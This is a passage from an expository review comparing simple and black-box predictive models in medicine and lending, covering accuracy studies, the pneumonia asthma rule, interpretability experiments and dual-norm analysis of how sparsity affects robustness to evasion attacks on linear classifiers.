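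Later clinical studies mostly agree with the review, but many are too small to be conclusive. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* followed 78 patients after an operation for bleeding around the brain. With five inputs, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.881 and XGBoost, a widely used version of gradient boosting, reached 0.885. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more, so the similar scores don't show that the methods are equally accurate.

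Small samples also encourage overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. In *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients*, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.999 on the training cases and 0.722 on new ones. Logistic regression scored 0.780 on the training cases and 0.875 on the new ones. Models usually do worse on new cases, so chance in how the researchers divided the data probably raised the second score.

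Reviews of single conditions differ on whether regression or machine learning is more accurate. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which patients will recover poorly even after a blocked brain artery is reopened. It reports a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine learning. The regression models ranged from 0.78 to 0.87, and the machine learning models from 0.65 to 0.98. For leaks after stomach cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* reports a higher AUC for machine learning than for regression (0.846 versus 0.775), but the machine learning figure comes from only two studies and the difference may be due to chance.

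### Boosted trees and pretrained models

In lending, the newest evidence suggests that logistic regression is less accurate than a new kind of deep network for tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares logistic regression with one of these networks, TabPFN-3. The developers train such a network once, on many other tables. A bank then gives it past loans and their outcomes together with a new application, and the network makes a prediction without further training. TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on each of the 14 datasets of loan defaults. If the two methods were equally good and the datasets independent, this would happen by chance about once in 16,000 times.

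TabPFN-3 could win on all 14 datasets by only a few thousandths each time, which would show that it is the better method but not that the difference is large enough to matter. A lender would have to weigh the gain against the work of validating a network that nobody can interpret and of giving applicants reasons for its decisions.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 real datasets of small to medium size, found that deep networks and pretrained models performed as well as boosted trees or better. Defenders of simple models can therefore no longer add that deep networks do badly on tables and that boosted trees are the only serious competition. The benchmark also avoids some of the faults in the older medical studies. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes how the organisers fix the division into training and test cases in advance,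 so that every method is tested on the same cases.

In medicine the pretrained models have had mixed results. The developers' report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), lists clinical uses of the TabPFN models, including early detection of pancreatic cancer, but the developers chose which successes to list, so the list is weak evidence. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tests TabPFN-3 against XGBoost on eight clinical datasets. TabPFN-3 led on diabetes (0.842 to 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 to 0.885), in both cases by less than the margin of error. XGBoost led clearly on MIMIC (0.819 to 0.792) and eICU (0.792 to 0.759), two large collections of intensive-care records. A hospital therefore can't assume that the newest model is the most accurate for its patients and has to run the comparison itself.

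### The asthma rule

A model can also score well on accuracy and still contain a dangerous mistake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. This large gap counts against Rudin's view, although on a second dataset the network's lead was only about 0.02.

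The project nevertheless rejected the networks. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, had produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

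The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern about asthma. The researchers knew ways to correct this, such as removing asthma as an input, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had wrongly learned. For example, pregnant women might also receive more intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

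An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients and the asthma rule made predictions for them more accurate. Finding it required a readable model and a reader who knew that asthma is dangerous.

A very short model can be easier to read but reveal less about the data. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with an additive model of 56 terms, they found that it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, probably for the same reason. They also found that the records gave a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, because staff had entered normal or unmeasured rates that way. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the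 rules from the 1990s had contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those problems at the time.

The additive models also did well on accuracy. Caruana and colleagues reported these AUCs for predicting death from pneumonia and a return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia (46 inputs) | Return to hospital (3,956 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
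| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The last model in the table adds terms for selected pairs of inputs, such as age together with cancer. It matched or beat the black boxes on both tasks, as Rudin would expect, while plain logistic regression fell about 0.03 behind on the second. But the model with pairs had more than 4,000 terms for that second task. A doctor can look up the few terms that matter most for one patient, but nobody will read all of them to find another rule like the one about asthma. Making the model short enough to read in full might reduce its accuracy, and the table doesn't show by how much.

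### Whether readers catch mistakes

The pneumonia researchers were specialists who examined a model before anyone used it, whereas a loan officer or a ward doctor has to decide in each case whether to trust a model's prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this second situation. Online workers estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a model.

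The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. For each model, some participants could see the weights and others saw only a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions matched for all but one of the test apartments. Any difference between the groups using a model therefore came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

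After ten practice apartments, each participant saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had one bedroom and two or three bathrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who were shown the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. This supports premise 1 in the sense that people can work out what the model will predict. But people who were shown the weights of the eight-input model did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights.

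Seeing the short formula did not help people use the model better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula strayed as far from the model's predictions as people given the eight-input black box. The model was more accurate than its users, so they would have done better to copy its predictions. Participants reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-input model, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

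The results on catching mistakes were more surprising:

| Experiment | People recruited | Set-up | Effect of visible weights on catching mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Harmful for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant effect |
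| 4 | 800 | Two-input models only; half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from noticing the apartment's odd layout. A one-line warning removed the harm in the fourth experiment, which fits this explanation. People who could predict the model well may also have fixed on its inflated price before making their own estimate. This would fit the third experiment, where people had already committed to a price and the harm did not appear.

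These experiments are strong because the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and the second study reproduced the main results of the first with new participants. But the participants were members of the public, paid $2.50 at most, and every model was a linear regression of apartment prices. A doctor who knows the patient might spot an odd case whether or not the screen shows the model. The results give reason to doubt that a person who sees a short formula beside each case will notice when it goes wrong. Examining the model before use can still reveal problems, as it did with the asthma rule. A bank that relies on its loan officers to catch a scorecard's errors would probably gain more from an automatic warning about unusual applications than from showing the points on the screen.

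### Ordinary cases and chosen cases

Using few inputs does protect against honest mistakes. Rudin pointed out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, most forms with 130 entries will contain an error. The share is 73%, compared with 3% for forms with three entries. Simple models also lost little accuracy in most of the clinical comparisons, and a readable model is useful to a specialist. A hospital or bank therefore has good reason to rely on a simple model for the cases it normally sees.

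The AUC summarises performance on past patients or borrowers, so a model can score well and still fail badly on combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur. An opponent will look for those combinations. The two-input apartment model explained 82% of the variation in prices. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, which worked because apartments with more bathrooms usually have more bedrooms too. An owner who added two bathrooms to a one-bedroom apartment would raise its valuation by $700,000. Hardly anyone does this, so the flaw barely affects the model's measured accuracy, but a seller who wanted an inflated valuation would exploit it.

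Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this weak point by reading the model's weights, and used it to design the three-bathroom apartment in their study. They said the same analysis would have been harder with a black box. A bank's validation team can likewise find a fault in a scorecard and correct it before anyone exploits it, but an applicant who gets the scorecard first can find the fault and exploit it.

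## When fewer inputs shrink the attack surface

A linear model, such as logistic regression, bases its decision on a weighted sum of the inputs, so anyone who knows the weights can calculate how much an attacker must change to flip a decision, without running an attack. This calculation directly tests the third premise, that fewer inputs leave an attacker less to manipulate. Removing inputs tends to protect a linear model against small changes to every input, but it can expose the model to large changes to a few of them.

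### The distance to the threshold

A linear model's score for a case is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, on a common scale, w₁ to wₙ are their weights and b is a constant. Suppose the model approves applicants who score above zero and refuses the rest. The margin is then the gap between the score and zero. An attacker who changes the inputs by δ₁ to δₙ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, and the decision flips once this change has used up the margin.

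The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an optimal attack on a linear model when each input can change by at most ε (an L-infinity limit). It moves every input by the full ε, which changes the score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, |w₁| + … + |wₙ|.

An L1 attacker can change the inputs by a total of ε. Changing an input by one unit changes the score by the size of that input's weight, so the attacker changes only the input with the largest weight. This changes the score by ε times the size of that weight.

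An L2 attacker moves the score most by changing each input in proportion to its weight. The score then changes by ε times the L2 norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

One formula covers all three attackers:

smallest change that flips the decision = margin ÷ dual norm of the weights

The dual norm is the largest change in score that an attacker can cause with a budget of 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, derives it from Hölder's inequality, a standard upper bound on a sum of products. The L1 and L-infinity norms are each other's duals, and the L2 norm is its own dual.

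Small weights alone do not make a model robust. If a bank multiplies every weight and the constant by ten, the margin and the dual norm of the weights both grow tenfold, so an attacker still has to change the inputs by the same amount.

### Two weights of 2 or eight weights of 1

Model A has two inputs, each with a weight of 2, and Model B has eight inputs, each with a weight of 1. Both give an applicant a margin of 4.

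| Attacker's budget | Dual norm, A | Dual norm, B | Distance, A | Distance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| L1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| L2 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The two-input model is twice as hard to fool as the eight-input model under an L-infinity attack, because small changes to two inputs add up to less than small changes to eight. It is twice as easy to fool under an L1 attack, since each unit of change to one of its inputs moves the score twice as far. The models are equally hard to fool under an L2 attack only because the squared weights happen to add up to 8 in both.

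If an attacker tries to alter as few inputs as possible, the size of each change must also be limited, or one large false value would always be enough. If each input can move by at most 1, model A reaches the threshold after two altered inputs and model B after four. In general, the attacker starts with the input that has the largest weight and works down the list. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of software that detects malicious Android apps, derives the matching bound. If K inputs change by at most 1 each, the average change in the score per altered input is no more than the average of the K largest weights.

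Scorecards have this kind of cap built in, because an applicant can gain no more on an input than the difference in points between its worst and best bands. The refused applicant, for example, scored 81 against a pass mark of 110, with only 9 points for two or more late payments. If a clean record earns 39 points on the same card, hiding the late payments raises the total to 111, so the applicant passes with one lie. If no input could change the total by more than 10 points, the same applicant would have to lie about at least three inputs.

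### When removing an input changes the margin

The comparison of A and B assumed equal margins, but removing an input normally changes the margin along with the dual norm. To see both effects together, give each input a neutral value, chosen so that a case with neutral values throughout scores exactly zero. An input's own margin, m, is its distance from its neutral value. It is positive if the input supports the model's decision in this case and negative if it counts against it. The L-infinity distance then becomes

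(|w₁|m₁ + … + |wₙ|mₙ) ÷ (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

which is the weighted average of the inputs' own margins. Removing an input with a below-average margin raises the distance, and removing one with an above-average margin lowers it.

Suppose a model correctly refuses an applicant on the basis of three inputs. Late payments have a weight of 2 and an own margin of 1.2, the debt ratio has a weight of 2 and an own margin of 0.8, and years at the current address have a weight of 1 and an own margin of zero. If the bank drops an input and leaves the other weights alone, the distances are:

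| Model | Margin | L-infinity distance | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | 4.0 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Without years at address | 4.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| Without late payments | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Years at the address contributed nothing to the refusal but gave the attacker another input to change. Dropping that input makes the refusal harder for the L-infinity attacker to overturn. It makes no difference to the L1 attacker, who would have changed an input with a larger weight. Dropping late payments makes the refusal easier to overturn by every measure. A bank that removes inputs for security therefore has to know which ones are weak, and an input that is weak for this applicant may be the strongest evidence against another.

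The table also leaves out retraining. Suppose two documents report the same debts for an applicant, and a model gives each a weight of 1. If the bank discards one and retrains, the other will take a weight of about 2. The sum of the weights is still about 2, so the L-infinity distance stays about the same. But if these were the inputs with the largest weights, the L1 distance falls by about half, and the applicant has to forge one document instead of two. Feature selection usually aims to remove such duplicates, which add little accuracy but make forgery more work.

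### The best weights against each attacker

A modeller who can choose the weights freely should choose them differently for each attacker. Suppose a typical good borrower has an own margin of 3 on the debt ratio and 1 on income, and a typical bad borrower has the same margins on the other side. The table gives a typical borrower's distance from the threshold under three sets of weights:

| Weights on debt ratio and income | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
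|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 2.50 | 3.16 | 3.33 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.00 |

Using the debt ratio alone is the best defence against an L-infinity attacker, who can change every input slightly. The best weights are proportional to the margins against an L2 attacker and equal against an L1 attacker, even though income is much weaker evidence than the debt ratio. With real borrowers, the best model against an L-infinity attacker usually keeps more than one input, because different inputs are informative about different people.

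*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates an older result that extends this to whole datasets. The result applies when some linear model classifies every training case correctly. Among the linear models that give every case a score of at least 1 on the correct side, the most robust is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm.

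They also showed that the training method can determine which attacks a model resists best, even when the modeller adds no penalty. If inputs outnumber training cases, infinitely many linear models may fit the data perfectly, and which one the modeller gets depends on the training method. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the model most robust to L2 changes. A method that adjusts one weight at a time approaches the one most robust to L-infinity changes, and a method that moves every weight by the same amount approaches the one most robust to L1 changes. This matters more in genetics than in lending, where a bank has far more past loans than inputs and no linear model classifies them all correctly.

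### Penalising weights and training against an attacker

For data that no linear model can sort perfectly, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a penalty on the weights is equivalent to training against a worst-case attacker. A support vector machine (SVM), in its basic form, is a linear model that incurs no loss for a case with a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For any other case, the loss grows by one for every unit the score falls short. Suppose an attacker can disturb the training cases by a total of c, divided among them in any way. The weights that minimise the loss after the worst such attack are the same weights that minimise

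c × (dual norm of w) + total loss without an attack

The proof relies on the fact that no linear model separates the data, so at least one case is already on the wrong side of the threshold. An attacker who uses the whole budget on that case raises its loss by c times the dual norm. Splitting the budget among several cases cannot raise the total loss more, because each part adds at most its share of that amount.

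Each penalty therefore corresponds to a particular attacker. The LASSO penalty, an L1 norm, prepares a model for small changes to every input. An L2 penalty, which is close to ridge, prepares it for changes of limited L2 norm. A penalty on the largest weight alone prepares it for an L1 attacker, who can make only a limited total change but can put all of it into one input. A bank that uses LASSO to get a short scorecard is also, in effect, training against applicants who slightly misstate every answer. This is the wrong preparation if its applicants are more likely to forge one payslip.

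The attacker in this theorem is weak because all the training cases share a single budget. Xu and colleagues considered a separate budget for each case too pessimistic, which is reasonable for random errors in the data. But separate budgets are more realistic for evasion attacks. In lending, for example, one applicant's lie does not use up the next applicant's chance to lie.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) analyzes attacks that can change each case separately by up to δ. In classification, the worst attack subtracts δ times the dual norm from every case's margin before the loss is calculated. The dual norm still determines the damage, but the training problem is no longer exactly LASSO or ridge.

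Ribeiro and colleagues adversarially trained linear models to predict how far diabetes had progressed in 442 patients from ten inputs, including age, body mass index and blood pressure. As they raised the L-infinity attack budget, more weights fell to zero, and the weights were almost indistinguishable from those LASSO produced as its penalty rose. Training against an L2 attacker gave results much like ridge regression and did not select inputs in this way. When the budget was large enough, every weight became zero, so the model made the same prediction for every patient. An attacker could not change that prediction by altering the inputs, but it was also useless to doctors.

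A penalty designed for one kind of attack can leave a model vulnerable to another. A hundred weights of 0.1 have an L2 norm of 1 but an L1 norm of 10, so a model that looks safe under the L2 measure may be ten times more sensitive to small changes in every input. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that when a model fits its training data with the smallest possible L2 norm and then faces an L-infinity attack, the bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of inputs. They also gave simulated examples in which more inputs made a model more robust, but in those examples the norm used in fitting matched the attack.

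### Even weights in spam and malware filters

Designers of spam filters had suspected for years that evenly distributed weights would make evasion harder. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used Xu and colleagues' theorem to explain when even weights should help. They modelled the spammer as an L1 attacker because spammers want to change few words. The matching regularizer penalizes the largest weight, and when the penalty is strong, the weights tend to have the same size. They called the resulting classifier the infinity-norm SVM.

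They measured the evenness of a model's weights as

E = (sum of the weights' sizes) ÷ (number of inputs × largest weight)

which is 1 when all the weights have equal size and 1/n when only one of n weights differs from zero. Model B has an evenness of 1. If model A also started with eight inputs and discarded six, its evenness is 4 ÷ (8 × 2), or 0.25. Counted over its two remaining inputs alone, A's evenness is also 1, so a short scorecard can look perfectly balanced and still depend heavily on every entry.

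Demontis and colleagues tested five SVMs with different penalties on two kinds of malicious content. For spam, they used a public collection of about 75,000 emails, and the inputs were which of 200 selected words each email contained. The attacker could add or remove words. For malicious PDF files, the inputs were counts of 114 keywords, each standing for an action the file performs. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing one might break the file. In both tests the attacker knew the model completely. The researchers trained each SVM on 500 cases, attacked the malicious cases among another 500, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

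The infinity-norm SVM lost performance most slowly on both tasks as the attacker changed more inputs. Demontis and colleagues concluded that it could "drastically outperform" the standard SVM, which uses an L2 penalty, against sparse attacks (attacks that change few inputs). The result agrees with the theory, but the tests used small samples and assumed that attackers had perfect knowledge. All five SVMs also started from the same inputs, so the tests show the effect of spreading weight across those inputs, not the effect of using fewer of them.

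Even weights have a cost, since the infinity-norm SVM generally uses every input. Demontis and colleagues proposed a compromise that penalises

(1 − ρ) × (sum of the weights' sizes) + ρ × (largest weight)

where the modeller sets ρ between 0 and 1. They called it the octagonal penalty because, for a model with two inputs, all the pairs of weights with the same penalty form an octagon. A low ρ favours few inputs and a high ρ favours even weights. Models A and B show where the balance tips. With ρ at 0.5, the penalty is 3 for A and 4.5 for B. With ρ at 0.9, it is 2.2 for A and 1.7 for B, and the two are equal at 0.8.

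Xu and colleagues' theorem implies that this penalty also suits defence against a mixed attacker, one who can change every input a little and also make larger changes up to a fixed total. That describes many loan applicants better than a pure L1 or L-infinity attacker does. In the spam and PDF tests, the octagonal SVM was reasonably secure and used far fewer inputs than the infinity-norm SVM. However, all the models were tuned to score well on a mixture of AUC, evenness and sparsity, so the results did not reflect a free choice between accuracy and security.

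On the PDF files, the octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM but was more secure. Demontis and colleagues explained that their measure of evenness counts every weight, while this attacker could only add keywords. Adding a keyword doesn't help the attacker if its weight marks it as suspicious. Security therefore depends on how evenly the model spreads the weights that the attacker can use, which in lending depends on which inputs an applicant can alter.

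The ranking of the models also changed with the attack. Demontis and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 9 until the models misclassified it as an 8. The infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs resisted better when the attack concentrated its changes on a few pixels, while the standard SVM and another with an L2 component did better when it spread small changes over many pixels. This visual illustration used only one digit, so it supports the theory only weakly.

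The Android study reached a similar conclusion about spreading weight. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), attackers could fool the original detector, Drebin, by adding a negligible number of features to an app. The defence in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* sets an upper and a lower limit on each weight, and the designer can choose different limits for inputs that are easier or harder to manipulate. An attacker then has to change more of the app, and every change risks breaking the malicious code. The same paper describes this as a trade-off between security and sparsity. The trade-off holds when the attacker is limited by the number of changes, but not when the attacker makes tiny changes everywhere.

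### Sparse linear models and sparse networks

Sparsity looks much better in work on images, where the usual threat is a small change to every pixel. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, trained a linear SVM to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It was right 98.2% of the time, but an L-infinity attack that moved each pixel by an eighth of its range reduced its accuracy to zero. They then rewrote each image as a sum of simple patterns and kept only the strongest 2% of those patterns. With this filter, the attack lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point if the attacker did not know about the filter and by about 4 points if the attacker did.

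In their analysis, keeping K of N patterns cuts the effect of the simpler attack to about K/N of its original size. The L1-norm argument applies here too, because the attacker has fewer terms to add up. But the filter picks different patterns for each image, while a bank that selects inputs uses the same list for everyone. The reduction also depends on the attack being too weak to change which patterns are strongest.

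Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, turned the argument into a theorem about a linear model's average performance. They assumed that the two classes are equally common and that the model is right about a share t of each. With μ₊ and μ₋ as the average inputs of the correctly classified cases in the two classes, they showed that

average L2 distance = (t/2) × w·(μ₊ − μ₋) ÷ (L2 norm of w)

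accuracy under L-infinity attack ≤ (t/2) × w·(μ₊ − μ₋) ÷ (ε × L1 norm of w)

The average L2 distance counts misclassified cases as zero. The first line is largest when the weights are proportional to the gaps between the two class averages, so dropping inputs helps only if the classes do not differ on them. The second line is better for weights with a small L1 norm relative to the gap in scores, which tends to mean few inputs. But it is only an upper limit, so a sparse model with a high limit could still do badly under attack.

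Their experiments agreed with both lines. They trained ten linear models to tell 1s from 7s, with an average accuracy of 99.17%, then repeatedly set the smallest third of the remaining weights to zero and retrained. Accuracy under L-infinity attack tended to rise as more weights were set to zero. The average L2 distance stayed about the same or fell slightly; under one attack, it fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round. The L2 distance began to fall well before ordinary accuracy did, so a modeller who tracked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the loss.

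The theorem does not apply to deep networks, because it requires one fixed weight for each input and a network's gradient differs from case to case. For networks, Guo and colleagues instead used the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change near a given case. Dividing the gap by this constant gives a distance within which no attack can succeed. They showed that an upper limit on the constant falls, on average, as connections inside the network are removed at random.

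This argument applies to both L2 and L-infinity attacks, and Guo and colleagues found that moderate pruning (removing connections) improved resistance to both. But a smaller limit on the constant does not guarantee a more robust network, since pruning can also shrink the gap between the scores. Pruning in practice also removes the smallest weights rather than a random selection. Guo and colleagues noted that two other studies from about the same time had reached opposite conclusions about pruning and robustness.

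Extreme pruning could be harmful. Guo and colleagues attacked two heavily compressed networks for reading digits, along with the full networks they came from:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under L-infinity attack | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, full | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, compressed | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, full | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
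| LeNet-5, compressed | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The smaller L2 distances mean both compressed networks were easier to fool with L2 changes. Only the first gained any protection against the L-infinity attack.

None of this is evidence for giving a deep network fewer inputs, because a pruned network can still use all of them. In their tests on colour photographs, Guo and colleagues left the first layer unpruned to protect accuracy, so the network kept all its connections to the pixels.

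*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tests a method that first combines the inputs into new quantities, each built from only some of the original inputs. When a linear model makes the final decision, a dual-norm calculation gives the exact distance the inputs can move before the decision can change, and sparse combinations can increase that distance. With a small neural network, the guarantee is no longer exact, but the sparse version was still more robust in the experiments. Each input may still appear in some combination, so the method doesn't necessarily reduce the number of inputs.

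Training a network against L-infinity attacks also does not produce a short list of inputs. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for a linear classifier, such training amounts to a LASSO-like penalty on the weights. In a network, the penalty applies to the gradient and is averaged over the cases. The gradient tends towards zero for many cases, and only some inputs matter for those near the threshold. Those inputs can differ between applicants, so a bank using such a network might still have to collect and verify every input on the form.

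## What experiments find when inputs are removed

Experiments seem to disagree about whether removing inputs makes a model easier to fool. Spam filters with fewer inputs were easier to evade, but later work on handwritten digits, malware and network traffic found that models with fewer inputs were harder to fool. The dual-norm result predicts a split like this, because it implies that models with few inputs are strong against slight changes to every input and weak against large changes to a few. But the disagreement also comes partly from how researchers report the attacker's effort and partly from which inputs they removed.

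### Spam filters with 1,000 to 20,000 words

The dispute goes back to *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), first published in a journal in 2014. Biggio, Fumera and Roli took the first 20,000 emails from TREC 2007, a public collection, then trained spam filters on the first half and tested them on the second. Each input recorded whether an email contained a particular word. They ranked the words by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about whether the email is spam, and kept the top 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000. For each list they trained a linear SVM and a logistic regression, making eight filters.

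The attacker knew every weight and could insert or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each spam email. The attacker started with the words that had the largest weights, inserting those that count as legitimate and misspelling those that count as spam. Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack by editing the list of words, so nobody checked whether the altered emails still made sense to a customer.

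The study scored each filter with a partial AUC, which covers only the settings where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate mail. Every filter's score reached zero after 30 to 50 words were changed. According to Bao and colleagues, the study concluded that feature selection makes models less robust to evasion, and Zhang and colleagues later took the same view.

The same figures suggest that the extra words gave little protection. The largest filter used twenty times as many words as the smallest, but it failed completely after at most 1.7 times as many changes. Presumably the ranking put the most informative words first, and the extra 19,000 had small weights.

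### The case for relative distances

Bao and colleagues objected to comparing models by total change. They proposed dividing the smallest change that flips a decision by a factor that depends on the number of inputs, n. The factor is n for L1 changes, the square root of n for L2 changes, and 1 for L-infinity changes. If every input runs from 0 to 1, the factor is the largest possible change, so the normalised distance is the share of that maximum the attacker needs. For example, a total (L1) change of 2 is 20% of the maximum for a model with ten inputs and 2% for a model with a hundred.

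The researchers tested logistic regressions trained with LASSO penalties of different strengths. Their software left some weights tiny instead of exactly zero, so they removed any weight below 0.01, or below 0.1 for the PDF files. They trained each model on nine tenths of the data and attacked cases from the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been held out once. The attack used the gradient to change a case's inputs within a set limit, and a search found the smallest limit at which the attack worked.

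For a single figure, they averaged the three normalised distances into a security score. The table compares models with ten inputs to models with all of them:

| Task | All inputs | Cases | Security score with ten inputs | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s and 9s | 784 pixels | 14,251 | About 5 times as high | About 4.5% |
| Ransomware and harmless programs | 232 counts of system calls | 1,770 | About 3.5 times as high | About 6% |
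| Malicious and harmless PDF files | 114 keywords | 11,944 | About 1.7 times as high | 0.3% |

Removing fewer inputs reduced accuracy less. With 100 pixels, the digit model was about twice as secure as the full one and lost about 1.5% in accuracy. With 50 inputs, the ransomware model also doubled its security score and lost very little accuracy.

In raw distances, however, the full digit model took three times as much total change (L1) to fool as the ten-pixel model. The L2 distance was about the same for every model except the smallest, where it was lower. Small models were harder to fool only by L-infinity distance. The dual norm predicts this pattern, and the L1 result agrees with the spam study. The two sides therefore found similar results but disagreed about how to report them.

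After normalisation, the ten-pixel model was ahead on all three measures, by a factor of 4 for L1, 7 for L2 and 10 for L-infinity. But the L1 figures are inconsistent. If the model's raw distance is a third as long and the number of inputs falls from 784 to 10, its normalised distance should be about 26 times as long, not 4. One of the two published figures must be wrong, though the ten-pixel model is ahead after normalisation either way.

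The security score also favours small models. The average change per input can't exceed the largest change, and the L2 equivalent lies between them. The normalised L-infinity distance, which measures the largest change, is therefore always at least as large as the other two distances and has the most influence on the score's average. It also measures the attack that small models resist best.

Bao and colleagues used an artificial example to explain why removing inputs should help. They drew ten points from each of two classes. The first input was centred on 2 for one class and 4 for the other, while the second was centred on 3 for both, so it was useless for telling them apart. An SVM given only the first input learned a boundary close to the ideal one. An SVM given both fitted chance patterns in the second input, which tilted its boundary away from the ideal, and an attacker could exploit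 the gap between the two boundaries to cause errors.

The second input resembles years at the current address in the earlier loan example, where dropping that input raised the L-infinity distance but left the L1 distance unchanged. The artificial example gives a good reason to drop useless inputs, but it doesn't show what happens when the dropped input was informative. It also has only twenty data points. A model trained on a bank's 100,000 past loans, with a dozen inputs, would give a useless input a weight much closer to zero.

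### When to divide by the number of inputs

Normalisation can change how models A and B compare. A has two inputs, each with a weight of 2, and B has eight inputs, each with a weight of 1. Before normalisation, the L1 distance is 2 for A and 4 for B, which favours B, and the L2 distances are equal. After normalisation, A's distance is 1.0 and B's is 0.5 under all three norms, the same as their raw L-infinity distances. When a model's weights are all equal, normalising makes every attacker look like one who changes all the inputs slightly, which is the attacker that small models handle best.

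The spam filters show why measuring an attack by the share of inputs changed can mislead. Suppose the 1,000-word filter failed after 30 changes and the 20,000-word filter after 50. The attacker changed 3% of the first filter's inputs and 0.25% of the second's, so the small filter looks twelve times as secure. But the spammer did less work to defeat the small filter, because leaving a word unchanged takes no effort.

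Another way to test the measure is to add inputs that do nothing. If a bank adds 90 inputs with negligible weights to a ten-input model, the decisions and the effort needed to overturn them stay the same. The normalised L1 distance falls by a factor of ten, although a measure of the attacker's effort should not change.

Dividing makes more sense for images, where the idea comes from. Bao and colleagues took their scaling from Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who wanted to keep the ratio of picture to noise constant across images of different sizes. If a scanner doubles its resolution in both directions, the picture looks the same, but a smudge covers four times as many pixels and so the total change is four times as large. Dividing by the number of pixels corrects for this.

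It can also be right for lending, depending on how the bank checks applications. Take again the attacker who must change 3 inputs out of 10 to fool a small model, or 8 out of 100 to fool a large one:

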